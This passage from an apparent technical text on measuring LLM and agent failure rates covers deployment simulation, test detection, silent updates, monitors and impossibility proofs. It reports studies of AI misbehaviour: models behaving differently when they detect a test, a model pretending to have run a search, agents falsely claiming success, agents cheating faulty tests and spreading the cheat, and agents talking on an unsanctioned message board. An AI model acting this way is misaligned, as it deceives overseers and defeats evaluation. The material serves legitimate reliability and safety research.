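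A change in the mix of tasks matters more when a model's failure rate varies more between tasks. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, present HIP-LLM, a Bayesian method that estimates reliability for each type of task and then weights the results by an operational profile. It uses a range of priors, so it gives a range of estimates. One experiment varied only the mix of the two sets of reading questions from the earlier GPT-4o example. The table gives the failure rates that the raw scores imply for GPT-4o and for Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose scores on the two sets are closer together.

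| Share of harder questions | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.7% | 10.6% |
| 51.7% | 27.6% | 13.1% |
| 90% | 41.2% | 15.4% |

The two models look similar on the first mix, but GPT-4o fails almost three times as often as the other model on the last. The size of GPT-4o's weakness is uncertain, because the paper's table of scores ranks it last of four models on the harder set, while the discussion of the same results ranks it second. The researchers also invented the mixes, because they had no record of real use.

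### Replaying real conversations before release

Nobody can sample next month's traffic, but a company with a popular service can use last month's. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI does this:

1. Pick a user's message at random from recent conversations with the current model, and keep the conversation up to that point.
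2. Have the unreleased model write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Have another model label each reply for every known kind of misbehaviour, and use the share it flags as the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same labelling to real replies and compare.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with identifying details removed. They came from the "Thinking" versions of four successive models, GPT-5, 5.1, 5.2 and 5.4. The 20 failure categories include hateful or sexual content, invented facts and false statements about what a tool returned. All the rates measure how often the judge flagged replies, so its errors affect both the forecast and the outcome.

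The main study covers only part of OpenAI's traffic. It leaves out Temporary Chats, OpenAI employees, ChatGPT Enterprise, the API and the coding tool Codex. It also leaves out conversations with attached files and users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. A firm that runs a billing assistant through the API therefore can't assume these rates apply to its assistant.

The team registered its first set of forecasts for GPT-5.4 on March 6, 2026, before the release, and a second set on April 20, after improving the simulation. No one on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day. The published results use the second set, so not all the forecasts were made before release. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and 5.2 were retrospective.

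### How good the forecasts were

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) compares predicted and actual rates across 60 forecasts. The correlation was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and the median error was a factor of 1.5.

Some failures are always common and others always rare, so estimates can correlate strongly with actual rates without predicting how those rates change. In the published GPT-5.4 figures, the simulation's estimates have a correlation of about 0.88 with actual rates, compared with about 0.87 for the assumption that every rate is unchanged from GPT-5.2.

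The simulation predicted the direction of larger changes much better than OpenAI's usual test, a set of hard prompts selected because they had made earlier models misbehave. Among the changes of at least a factor of 1.5 that both methods covered, the simulation got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases (92%), and the hard prompts in 7 of 13 (54%). Three of the hard prompts' six misses concerned extremist content, where they produced no failures in any version, so the test predicted no change.

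Williams and colleagues had also predicted that the simulation would be more accurate than assuming unchanged rates, but overall it was not (*p* = 0.66). It was closer in 8 of the 11 categories whose rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9, and an operator doesn't know beforehand which categories will change. They reported that the simulation had been slightly more accurate on average until they corrected one GPT-5.2 rate, which they had miscopied as 74 per 100,000 instead of 268.

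The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. Assuming the rate would stay the same as GPT-5.2's would have been wrong by a factor of about three.

Errors like these would make a confidence bound too low. The simulation predicted 127 invented facts per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 322. A sample of 100,000 replies with 127 failures gives a 95% upper bound of about 147 per 100,000, less than half the actual rate. The bound accounts for random sampling error but not for differences between the simulation and real use. Twelve of the 20 GPT-5.4 forecasts were too low.

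To find the source of the errors, the researchers also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. The model and the users were the same, so any difference from the real rates had to come from the simulated environment. The environment accounted for most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. This is encouraging because engineers can fix an environment more easily than they can predict what users will do.

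Tools are the hardest part of the environment to reproduce, because a candidate model can't safely act on live systems. A second model simulated the tools' responses for about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. At first, when another model was shown a real and a simulated session and asked to pick the real one, it chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected by chance, once the second model could consult the original session, the code as it stood at the time, past tool responses and read-only network services.

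Outside auditors don't have OpenAI's logs, so the researchers repeated the test with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. An error of that size is small enough to separate common failures from rare ones, but too large to support an upper limit on the failure rate.

### The lowest rate the study could detect

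After GPT-5.4's release, the team searched about 700,000 real conversations for kinds of misbehaviour missing from its list and found none. They calculate that this rules out new kinds that occur in 0.00286% or more of conversations, about 1 in 35,000. A behaviour at that rate would appear 20 times on average in the search, with only a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. Allowing for up to ten new kinds raises the total risk of error to 5%.

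The calculation assumes that the search finds every behaviour that occurs at least ten times. There is little evidence for this. It comes from a retrospective test in which the search found calculator hacking, a fairly common behaviour that had first appeared with GPT-5.1.

In its summary, OpenAI gives a different floor, saying the method can't be expected to measure behaviours rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. At that rate, 200,000 replayed conversations would contain about one failure, which is too few to estimate a rate. Jones and colleagues try to forecast such rare failures from the worst queries, but their method gives no confidence limits.

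### Simulated customers as a screen

A company can also simulate the customers. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) describes how the bank Nubank tests its support assistants in Brazil. A language model plays a customer with a problem, such as a lost card, and the simulator makes up the results of the assistant's tool calls. If a new version does well enough, it goes to a live trial, in which some real customers get it and others get the old one.

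To check the simulator, the researchers compared 250 simulated conversations with 1,000 real ones for each of four versions already in use. The simulated and real average failure scores had a correlation of 0.74, which the researchers call high. With only four versions, a correlation would have to exceed 0.95 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. The simulator ranked the best and worst versions correctly but swapped the middle two. For one version, the two scores differed by 12 percentage points.

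The simulated customers were also too wordy, writing at least 200 words in 14.9% of conversations, compared with 0.1% for real customers. Because the tool results were invented, the test couldn't reveal faults in the bank's own systems.

Nubank used simulation to choose which model to try with real customers, and that choice doesn't require accurate rates. It tested 29 configurations in more than 16,000 simulated conversations, which would have been impractical with real customers. One promising model often failed at looking up information in the simulation (35.2%, against 2.4% for the model in use), so the engineers revised its prompt. In the live trial, the share of customers who solved their problem without asking for a person rose by 8.8 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 8.0 to 9.7. That interval can support a claim about real use because it comes from real customers.

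### When a model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. If the model behaves differently in the two settings, *q(x)* in the test is not *q(x)* in use, and a larger sample only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity. That estimate can be too high or too low. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, point out that a model may behave well because it is being tested, or badly because it infers that its actions have no real consequences.

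Li and colleagues showed 12 models transcripts of tests and of real conversations, and asked each model to tell the two apart. They scored each model by the chance that it rated a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation. Guessing would score 0.5, and the models scored from 0.76 to 0.89. Within each company's family of models, the newest scored highest.

These scores show what models can do when asked, not whether they consider the question unprompted or act on the answer. There is some evidence that they act on it. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) summarises experiments in which models took fewer covert actions when they reasoned explicitly about being tested, and more when researchers removed that reasoning. But *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) ran eight experiments on 37 open models and found that detecting a test, changing behaviour and being easy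 to control were only weakly related. An operator therefore can't use a detection score to correct a failure rate.

Replaying real conversations removes most of the clues that a model is being tested. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, it labelled 98.9% to 100% of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones. They also searched the model's written reasoning for remarks about being evaluated for alignment. These appeared in 0.018% of real conversations and in 1.2% to 26.8% of alignment tests. The rate in replayed conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate in real ones.

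In this comparison, GPT-5.2 continued its own conversations. In a forecast for a new model, the new model continues an older model's conversations, so it may be able to tell that it is being tested. Li and colleagues found that the identity of the model that wrote a real conversation explained about 11% of the variation in how test-like the conversation seemed to other models. Regenerating up to nine of the last messages did not remove the effect.

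*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often a model mentions being tested during evaluations with how often it does so in real traffic, but warns that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

A test can still represent real use when the model suspects it is being tested. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) separates suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by the test environment. If a task looks like a test and users set the same task, the model will be equally suspicious in use, so the test still represents that use. Many of the real conversations that GPT-5.2 mistook for tests involved such tasks, with users trying out the model or asking for help with school assignments.

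### Changes behind the same name

A failure-rate claim covers one version of a system, but the supplier may change it without changing its name. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, held 20-turn conversations with ChatGPT on 14 themes, including conspiracies and delusions, and graded the replies. When they repeated the ChatGPT-5 test two months later under the same API name, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour had reversed. The sample was small, and the name ended in "latest", which gave users some warning that the model could change.

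Test results can differ even when the model version has not changed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites an older comparison of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, in which the same version gave a different answer 2.8% and 7.0% of the time when asked again. A measured change is evidence of an update only if it exceeds this background variation.

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a much more sensitive test, which uses token probabilities instead of the answer text. The test sends a service the single letter "x" several times and records the probabilities of the most likely first tokens of the reply. It then averages the logarithm of each token's probability and checks whether the averages have changed since the last test. The method can detect a single step of extra training. Hourly checks for a year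 would cost about 14 cents at GPT-4.1's prices, while the two methods the paper compares it with would cost $146 and $332. But only 23% of the services the researchers could reach report these probabilities.

Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 services every hour for more than four months. For six of the ten providers, they found between 0.8 and 2.2 likely changes per service per year. If changes arrive at a constant rate, a service from one of these six has a one-third to two-thirds chance of staying unchanged for six months. The test also reacts to new hardware or software that may not affect the failure rate, so an alarm is a reason to retest but doesn't show harm.

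Customers can rarely tell from published documents whether the system they are using is the one that was tested. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined nine AI companies. All nine offered dated or numbered versions, but none gave outsiders a way to verify that the system answering their requests was the one in the published safety tests. The name deepseek-chat covered ten documented releases in 19 months. Verification is technically possible. The hosting company Replicate identifies each version by a code calculated from its contents, so a tester can check later that nothing has changed.

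### Detecting requests outside the scenario

An operator who controls the system version still has to monitor the requests. One tool for this is a scope gate, which rejects or redirects requests outside the declared scenario. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) describes one that learns only from examples of permitted requests. It can mistakenly let an out-of-scope request through or turn a permitted one away.

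Suppose 2% of conversations fall outside the scenario and the gate misses 10% of those, or 0.2% of all conversations. Nobody has tested how the assistant handles the missed conversations, so they could all fail. That would add 0.2 percentage points to the failure rate, which is twice the limit if the claim is that at most 0.1% of conversations fail.

The miss rate is also hard to measure. Ordinary traffic shows how often the gate rejects legitimate requests, but measuring misses requires foreign requests, and no one has a representative sample of unforeseen requests. A 10% miss rate on questions about tax and medicine may not hold for other kinds of foreign requests.

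Monitors also miss some failures. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tests ways of catching agents that report success when they have failed. When each method flagged 10% of cases, a small purpose-built detector caught 72% of the false successes and the best language-model judge caught 13%. Half of the detector's flags were false alarms.

A gate examines requests one at a time, so it won't detect that permitted requests have become harder. To detect this, the operator has to keep judging a random sample of conversations. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) gives a test that raises an alarm only when a chosen failure rate has risen significantly, so harmless changes in traffic don't trigger it. Its false-alarm rate stays controlled however often the operator checks, as with the running score described earlier. *On Continuous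 Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) also proves limits on how long detection takes, under some conditions.

Detecting a rise in the failure rate can take a long time when failures are rare. Suppose the claimed limit is 0.1% and the true rate jumps to 0.5%. A running score designed for that jump takes about 740 to 1,140 judged conversations on average to reach 20, if it starts at 1 when the jump happens. If the service handles 10,000 conversations a day and people judge 100 of them, this takes 7 to 11 days. By then the service will have failed roughly 370 to 570 times.

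### When a claim should expire

A failure-rate claim should state in advance which changes would invalidate it. Abraham and Bucknall propose that AI companies respond to three kinds of change. A large shift in abilities or refusals would require a full new evaluation, a measurable drift in behaviour would require updated documents, and a change to a component, such as the instructions or a filter, would require disclosure.

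That is too lenient for a strict failure-rate claim, because a small change can matter. If *D* is the share of requests on which one version succeeds and the other fails, the new version's failure rate is at most the old rate plus *D*. But showing that *D* is below 0.1% takes 2,995 requests with no disagreements, as many as a new test of the failure rate. Even two runs of the same version will sometimes disagree. *RADE* (2026) uses a similar measure only to find the requests on which an update changed the type of response, for example from answering to refusing. It recommends testing every update on both a fixed set of requests and a fresh set. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes automatically blocking an update until it passes such tests.

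For the billing service, reasonable rules would be:

| Change | What happens to the claim |
|---|---|
| New model, instructions, filter, retrieval, tools or routing | Void until the new version passes a full test |
| Signs of an unannounced update | Suspended until the operator finds the cause or retests |
| New users or tasks outside the declared scenario | Still valid for the old scenario, but doesn't cover the new one |
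| Different mix of tasks inside the scenario | Recalculated with the new shares |
| New judge or rubric | Void until the operator judges the test conversations again |
| Alarm from failure monitoring | Withdrawn |
| Review date | Expires unless the operator has renewed it with recent conversations |

The review date matters even if nothing else prompts a review. In Williams and colleagues' data, the typical category varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models, although changes to ChatGPT's instructions may explain part of the weekly variation.

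A change in the mix of requests is the easiest change to handle if the operator has kept a separate failure-rate bound for each group. Suppose the upper bounds are 0.2% for easy requests and 6% for hard ones, and both hold simultaneously at 95% confidence. The overall bound is then about 0.3% when 2% of requests are hard and about 1.4% when 20% are. The operator can publish the new figure the same day without running another test, as long as the requests within each group are still like the ones it tested.

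## Failure rates of agents over many steps

Updating a bound for a new mix of requests is simple when each request is one trial, but it is harder to decide what counts as a trial for an agent. An agent is a language model that takes a series of actions with tools, such as looking up a record or issuing a refund, and uses each result to decide what to do next. A task can take dozens of steps, so a 1% failure rate per step is very different from a 1% failure rate per task.

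### From steps to tasks

Suppose the company lets the billing assistant issue refunds, and each refund takes 50 steps. If every step has an independent 1% chance of a failure that the agent never corrects, the share of refunds that fail is

1 − 0.99^50 = 39.5%.

To keep the failure rate per refund at 1%, the rate per step can be no higher than

1 − 0.99^(1/50) ≈ 0.02%.

Counting steps as trials takes about as much testing as counting whole refunds. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.02% per step takes about 14,900 steps without a failure. That is about the number of steps in 299 refunds, and 299 refunds without a failure would directly show a rate below 1% per refund with the same confidence. Counting refunds is also safer because it only requires the refunds to be independent of one another, not the steps within them.

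The formula also depends on what the 1% measures. It is exact if 1% is the chance of failing at a step after every earlier step has succeeded. If 1% is instead the share of all refunds that fail at each step, whether or not earlier steps failed, the overall failure rate could be anywhere from 1%, if the same refunds fail at every step, to 50%, if no refund fails at more than one step. The overall failure rate can never exceed the sum of the step rates, so a rate of 0.02% at each of 50 steps keeps it at or below 1%, however the failures are related.

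### Why real tasks depart from the formula

Agents correct some of their mistakes. An agent that errs at 5% of steps and corrects 80% of its errors leaves an uncorrected error at 1% of steps. To lower that rate to 0.02%, it would have to correct 99.6% of its errors.

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) found that when agents fail a task, they have often failed to recover from an earlier problem. Its benchmark, Thinkingbox, has 507 tasks from five kinds of business, including retail, hotel booking and car insurance. The agent talks to a simulated customer and uses the company's tools, and a program then checks the final state of the databases, including any changes the agent should not have made. Averaged over 14 models, 80% of failed runs mainly involved a tool error, an unsuccessful lookup or an unmet precondition from which the agent did not recover. The share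 was 97% for GPT-6 Astra. Some agents carried on as if the action had worked. The researchers assigned each failed run one dominant sign of trouble, which may not be its only cause.

The number of actions in a task poorly predicts how often these agents fail. Retail tasks take 4.4 actions on average, and the models completed 59% of them. If every action carried the same risk of failure, the models would complete about 57% of insurance tasks, which take 4.7 actions, and 35% of booking tasks, which take 8.8. They completed 33% of the insurance tasks and 40% of the booking tasks.

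Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, offer one explanation: a few decisions carry most of the risk. Their model describes text, one token at a time, rather than an agent's actions. If *k* of *n* tokens are "key", meaning that they depend on distant context or general knowledge, the chance that the whole output is correct is about

(1 − *a*)^*k* · (1 − *b*)^(*n* − *k*),

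where *a* is the error rate at key tokens and *b* is the much lower rate elsewhere. With a 1% error rate at every token, a 1,000-token text has a 0.004% chance of being entirely correct. If only 20 tokens carry that risk and the others almost none, the chance is 82%.

The evidence for this two-rate model comes from several earlier studies. One found that about 9% of tokens in natural text depend strongly on distant context. How well a model predicts those tokens correlates closely with its performance on long tasks, while how well it predicts the other 91% is almost unrelated. In another study, changing a strategically chosen 5% to 10% of tokens was enough to reverse a model's decisions.

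Reliability on long outputs depends on how *k*, the number of key tokens, grows with the output's length *n*. If *k* levels off, reliability stops falling with length. But if key tokens remain 9% of the text, *k* grows in proportion to *n*, and reliability still falls exponentially, though more slowly. The studies support the claim that key tokens are a small share of the text, but not that this share shrinks as the text gets longer. Arbuzov and colleagues present the idea that *k* grows more slowly than *n* as a hypothesis, and acknowledge that nobody has measured *k* and both error rates together on one benchmark.

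They also argue that errors cluster, because after getting a key token wrong, the model continues in a way that is consistent with the mistake. An agent can do the same: if it opens the wrong customer's account at step 3 of a 50-step refund, the remaining 47 steps may all be wrong too. Suppose this happens in 1% of refunds and nothing else ever goes wrong. Then 1% of refunds fail, and just under 1% of all steps fail. From that step failure rate, the formula for independent steps would give a refund failure rate of about 38%.

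A later paper, *The Architecture of Errors* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and colleagues, 2026), divides the key decisions further, into easy ones and a smaller number of hard ones. It cites evidence that failures within one kind of work are repetitive: two types of error accounted for 86% of the failures of 14 models on a coding test. The paper argues that an operator can therefore fix most failures in a narrow setting, though no finite set of fixes covers an unlimited setting. The share of hard decisions is unknown, because catalogues of errors don't record how many similar decisions the models got right.

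An agent that takes 50 steps to process a refund might make only three hard decisions: which account to refund, which rule to apply and how much to pay. If each goes wrong 1% of the time and the other steps almost never do, about 3% of refunds fail. Identifying the hard decisions helps an operator decide where to add checks. The claimed failure rate should still be based on the results of whole refunds, since the operator may have missed a fourth hard decision.

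### Success on every run

An agent's average success rate doesn't show whether it can repeat a task reliably. If *q(x)* is the chance of failing at task *x*, the average success rate is the average of 1 − *q(x)* over tasks, while the chance of succeeding *k* times in a row at the same task is the average of (1 − *q(x)*)^*k*. Li and colleagues ran each Thinkingbox task 20 times to estimate both.

| Model | Average success | Success in all 20 runs |
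|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 46.9% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% |

The right-hand column somewhat overstates success because it raises each task's observed success rate to the 20th power. A task with 19 successes and one failure, for example, still counts as 0.36 of a success.

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 fail at almost the same average rate, but GPT-6 Astra tends to fail at the same tasks each time. An operator could find those tasks and send them to staff. Kimi-K3's failures are spread over more tasks, so retrying would often work if something detects the first failure and the agent hasn't already changed the wrong record. Qwen3.8-27B completed 89% of tasks at least once in 20 attempts.

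The average is the relevant figure for a claim that counts one attempt at one task as a trial. Claude Opus 5 failed in about a third of attempts, which is far above the billing service's 2.5% limit. Success in all 20 runs matters to a customer who gives the agent the same job every week and needs it done correctly each time.

Other 2026 studies found similar gaps. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), 24 tasks were completed at least once in five runs, but only 12 of them were completed every time. A single run can't separate these 12 from the other 12, yet *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) notes that researchers too often base agent scores on one run. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) gave agents three attempts per task, and on one type of task, 11 of 13 agents did not get any task right all three times. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) also measures whether an agent's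 actions and costs are similar across runs, because varying sequences of actions are harder to audit.

A few runs provide little information about long streaks. *AgentWorld* (2026) gives the example of an agent that succeeds in eight of ten runs. The usual unbiased formula gives a 2.2% chance of eight successes in a row, while raising 80% to the eighth power gives 16.8%. Ten runs are too few to show which estimate is closer, because the 95% interval for the success rate runs from 44% to 97%, which corresponds to a chance of eight in a row between 0.2% and 82%.

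Running the same tasks more times can't replace adding more tasks either, for the same reason that repeated prompts add little to the effective sample size. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) simulated 20 tasks with 20 runs each. The standard error of the average was 7.3 percentage points, but treating the 400 runs as separate tasks gave an estimate of 2.5 points.

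After further training with Thinkingbox's checks as the reward, Qwen3.8-27B's average success on banking tasks rose from 48% to 62%, but its observed success rate fell on 28 of the 104 tasks. Some of those drops may be due to chance. Across the whole benchmark, the share of tasks the model completed at least once in 20 attempts barely changed, which suggests that training mainly made it more consistent at tasks it could already do.

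### Combining safeguards

An operator can add checks that stop a bad action before it takes effect. Suppose one check misses 10% of failures and another misses 5%. If their misses are independent, 0.5% of failures get past both. If the first check also misses every failure that the second misses, 5% get past both.

The share of failures that gets past both checks is the first check's miss rate multiplied by the second check's miss rate on the failures the first missed. This is 10% × 5% if the checks are independent and 10% × 50% in the worst case. The operator therefore has to test the second check on failures that got past the first. As with the guard described earlier, collecting enough of these failures can take about as many tasks as testing the whole system.

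Other safeguards protect against different dangers, so all of them have to work. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, give the example of a care-home robot with three layers. The first checks the robot's plan against its instructions and rules, the second checks that conditions in the building allow the plan, and the third controls the robot's movements. The layers succeed 95%, 90% and 92% of the time, and the robot is safe only if all three do. The paper calculates that chance in four ways:

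| Information used | Reported chance that all three layers succeed |
|---|---|
| Each layer's failure rate | At least 77.0% |
| Also how often each pair fails together | At least 83.0% |
| Also how often all three fail together | Exactly 82.6% |
| Each layer's success rate when the earlier layers succeed | Exactly 85.7% |

The agent's three steps have failure rates of 5%, 10% and 8%, so at most 23% of runs can include a failure, regardless of how the failures are related.

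The second figure can't be a lower bound on safety, because it is higher than the exact figure in the next row. Subtracting the 2% overlap for each of the three pairs lowers 23% to 17%, but this leaves out the 0.4% of runs in which all three layers fail. The 17% therefore understates the failure rate, so 83% is an upper bound on safety.

The last two calculations are both exact, and their results differ only because their inputs conflict. The last one assumes that the second layer succeeds in 94% of the runs in which the first succeeds. Given the layers' overall rates, the two must then fail together in 4.3% of runs, not the stated 2%, and the second must fail in 86% of the runs in which the first fails. With inputs that match the stated overlaps, the last calculation also gives 82.6%.

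Bensalem and colleagues describe the numbers as illustrative and the bounds as targets for certification, not certificates ready for use. They also note that standard sampling formulas don't apply directly to the steps of an agent's run, which is another reason to count complete runs.

Overlapping failures raise the overall failure rate in the example where one check is supposed to catch what another misses, but lower it in the example where every layer has to work and each layer's failure rate is fixed, because the failures fall in fewer runs.

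### Agents that influence one another

Complete runs are not independent if agents can see one another's work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one test was faulty, so every correct solution failed it. The agents had instructions not to write code just to pass particular tests, and to report any task they couldn't complete. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass.

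In the largest experiment, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the previous code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depends heavily on the task.

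Smaller experiments changed only what agents saw. Adding one cheat, marked as accepted, to the team's shared record raised the share of GPT-5.6 Luna agents that cheated from 44% to 96%, and of GPT-4.1 agents from 9% to 86%. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see such a cheat. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, so the results are better evidence of how cheating spreads than of how often it starts.

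Cheating spread even though an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats. Of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record, 59 cheated too, although the cheat was nearly always marked as rejected. Seeing a cheat can also affect an agent's next task. After seeing an accepted cheat, 70% of agents cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. The rate was 39% when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

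Counting agents as trials can make a bound far too low. Vaid's 12 networks contained 2,292 agents, excluding the planted ones. If none of these had cheated, the formula for independent trials would give a 95% upper bound of 0.13%. Counting each network as one trial would give 22%. The networks also worked on only two problems, so they provide little evidence about other tasks.

A supplier who counts agents separately needs evidence that they are separate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* cautions that agents probably found the board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat, so the influence of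 other agents may not explain all of their shared behaviour.

Agents can fail together without cheating. Suppose 1,000 billing agents share a file of notes, and on 1% of days one of them writes down a wrong refund rule that all the others follow. The average failure rate is about 1%, but a test of all 1,000 agents on one day has a 99% chance of finding no failures. Treating the agents as independent would then give an upper bound of 0.3% at 95% confidence, which is too low. To show with the same confidence that the agents follow a wrong rule on less than 1% of days, the operator needs 299 days without failures, however many agents work each day.

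## Proofs that no guarantee covers every use

Every bound so far applies only to a declared scenario. A universal guarantee would promise that a failure stays below a stated rate, or never happens, for every possible input and use. Several proofs show that some such guarantees are impossible, but most of these proofs rule out less than their titles suggest.

### The worst input

A failure rate is an average over an operational profile, and a universal guarantee has to hold for every profile, including one in which a user sends the same input every time. If the billing assistant always misreads one question about split payments, a customer who asks only that question gets a failure rate of 100%, however well it serves everyone else.

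The failure rate *p* = Σ *P(x)* · *q(x)* is a weighted average of the failure probabilities *q(x)* of individual inputs, so it can't exceed the largest of them. It equals the largest when the profile consists only of the worst input. A promise of less than 1% for every profile is therefore a promise of less than 1% on every input. If the system always gives the same answer to the same input, this means promising that it never fails.

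Showing by testing alone that a promised failure rate holds for every use would take at least 299 clean runs of every possible input. One input that fails more often than promised would refute the promise, but the argument doesn't prove that such an input exists. A program that only copies the amount due from an account record may have no such input. Claims about a limited range of usage profiles are also compatible with the argument, such as profiles in which no input is more than twice as common as in the test.

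### Hostile users

Attackers search for the input most likely to make the system fail, and they can try it repeatedly. If the most effective input they can find works once in 1,000 attempts on average, they have a 63% chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts and a 95% chance in 3,000. With unlimited attempts, success is practically certain unless the chance per attempt is zero.

A claim about hostile users must therefore state how many attempts they can make, how long their messages can be, how much time and computing power they have, and what they know about the system. If every attempt within those limits succeeds with probability at most *u*, whatever happened in earlier attempts, then the probability that at least one of *N* attempts succeeds is at most *N* · *u*. For example, keeping *u* below 0.005% is enough to keep the chance of any success in 1,000 attempts below 5%.

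An operator could hire testers and count each tester's whole effort as one trial. The resulting bound would apply to attackers who resemble the testers, but nobody can draw a random sample of future attackers.

### Inputs that nobody tested

Success on some inputs is evidence about others only if something links them. Suppose the assistant answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and a tester checks 500 of the answers and finds no errors. If nothing links the questions, any of 2^500 sets of correct answers is possible for the other 500. The test results would be the same whether the assistant was right about all of those 500 or wrong about all of them.

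The no-free-lunch theorem applies this reasoning to training. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (Suzuki, He and colleagues, 2025) gives a version for language models. If the training examples cover at most half of the possible yes-or-no questions, then for any training method, some set of correct answers gives an expected failure rate of at least 25%. The model has to guess on at least half of the questions, and half of those guesses are wrong when averaged over all possible sets of answers. At least one set must be as bad as the average. If each question has infinitely many possible answers, the figure rises to 50%.

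Real subjects aren't arbitrary in this way. Anyone who knows the rule for late fees can answer thousands of new questions about them. The theorem allows for models that answer new questions correctly, but it shows that their success depends on regularities in the subject, which test results alone don't establish.

Random sampling links tested questions to future ones because both come from the same profile, even if they don't resemble one another. This supports a bound on the overall failure rate, but not a claim that any particular untested question is safe.

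That link no longer holds if real use differs from the test in a way the tester hasn't noticed. Suppose the assistant fails whenever a message comes from the company's new phone app, which accounts for 1 in 10,000 test messages but half of real ones. A test of 5,000 messages has a 61% chance of including none from the app, yet the failure rate in use is at least 50%. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) proves that no test based only on inputs and outputs can reliably estimate the risk for such systems if the expected number of test cases that trigger the failure stays small. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, a system could have a trigger that no efficient tester could find without a secret key. These results show that such systems are possible, but they don't show that any particular assistant is one.

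### What no checker can decide

When testing can't cover every input, a tester can analyse the program instead, but Rice's theorem limits what this analysis can establish. The theorem covers every property of the function a program computes that some programs have and others lack. For each such property, no algorithm can correctly determine, for every program, whether the program has it.

A similar proof works for safety. For any program A, we can write a program B that runs A in isolation and then, if A finishes, changes a customer's account. B is unsafe exactly when A finishes. A checker that correctly sorted all programs into safe and unsafe would therefore determine which programs finish, and Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can do that. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) uses this kind of proof because Rice's theorem covers only the function a program computes, whereas a program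 breaks a rule by what it does while running.

The proof shows that no single method works for all programs. Engineers can still prove that a particular program is safe, for instance by showing that it contains no instruction that changes an account.

Rice's theorem does not strictly apply to a fixed language model with limited input and output and fixed-precision arithmetic. Such a model has finitely many possible inputs and replies, so a computer could in principle check them all. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (2024) shows that no algorithm can determine, for every transformer encoder (a type of network closely related to those behind chatbots), whether it accepts any input at all. But an algorithm can determine this if the input has a maximum length or the arithmetic has a fixed width, though it may need a very large amount of computation. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe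 program* (2026) also finds that exact evaluation is possible for finite models.

A fixed model has too many possible outputs to check every one. Yang and colleagues calculate that even GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, has about 10^47 possible outputs of just ten tokens. Checking all of them for a single prompt, at a billion a second, would take about 3 × 10^30 years.

*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) points out that one pass through a fixed-precision model is a bounded computation, but a model with external memory can in principle run any program. No general checker can then decide, for every such agent, whether it is safe. The proof needs unlimited memory and running time, which no real agent has. If the operator limits each refund to 50 steps, a tester can always decide whether a given run breaks a rule by running it, but there are still far too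 many possible runs to check.

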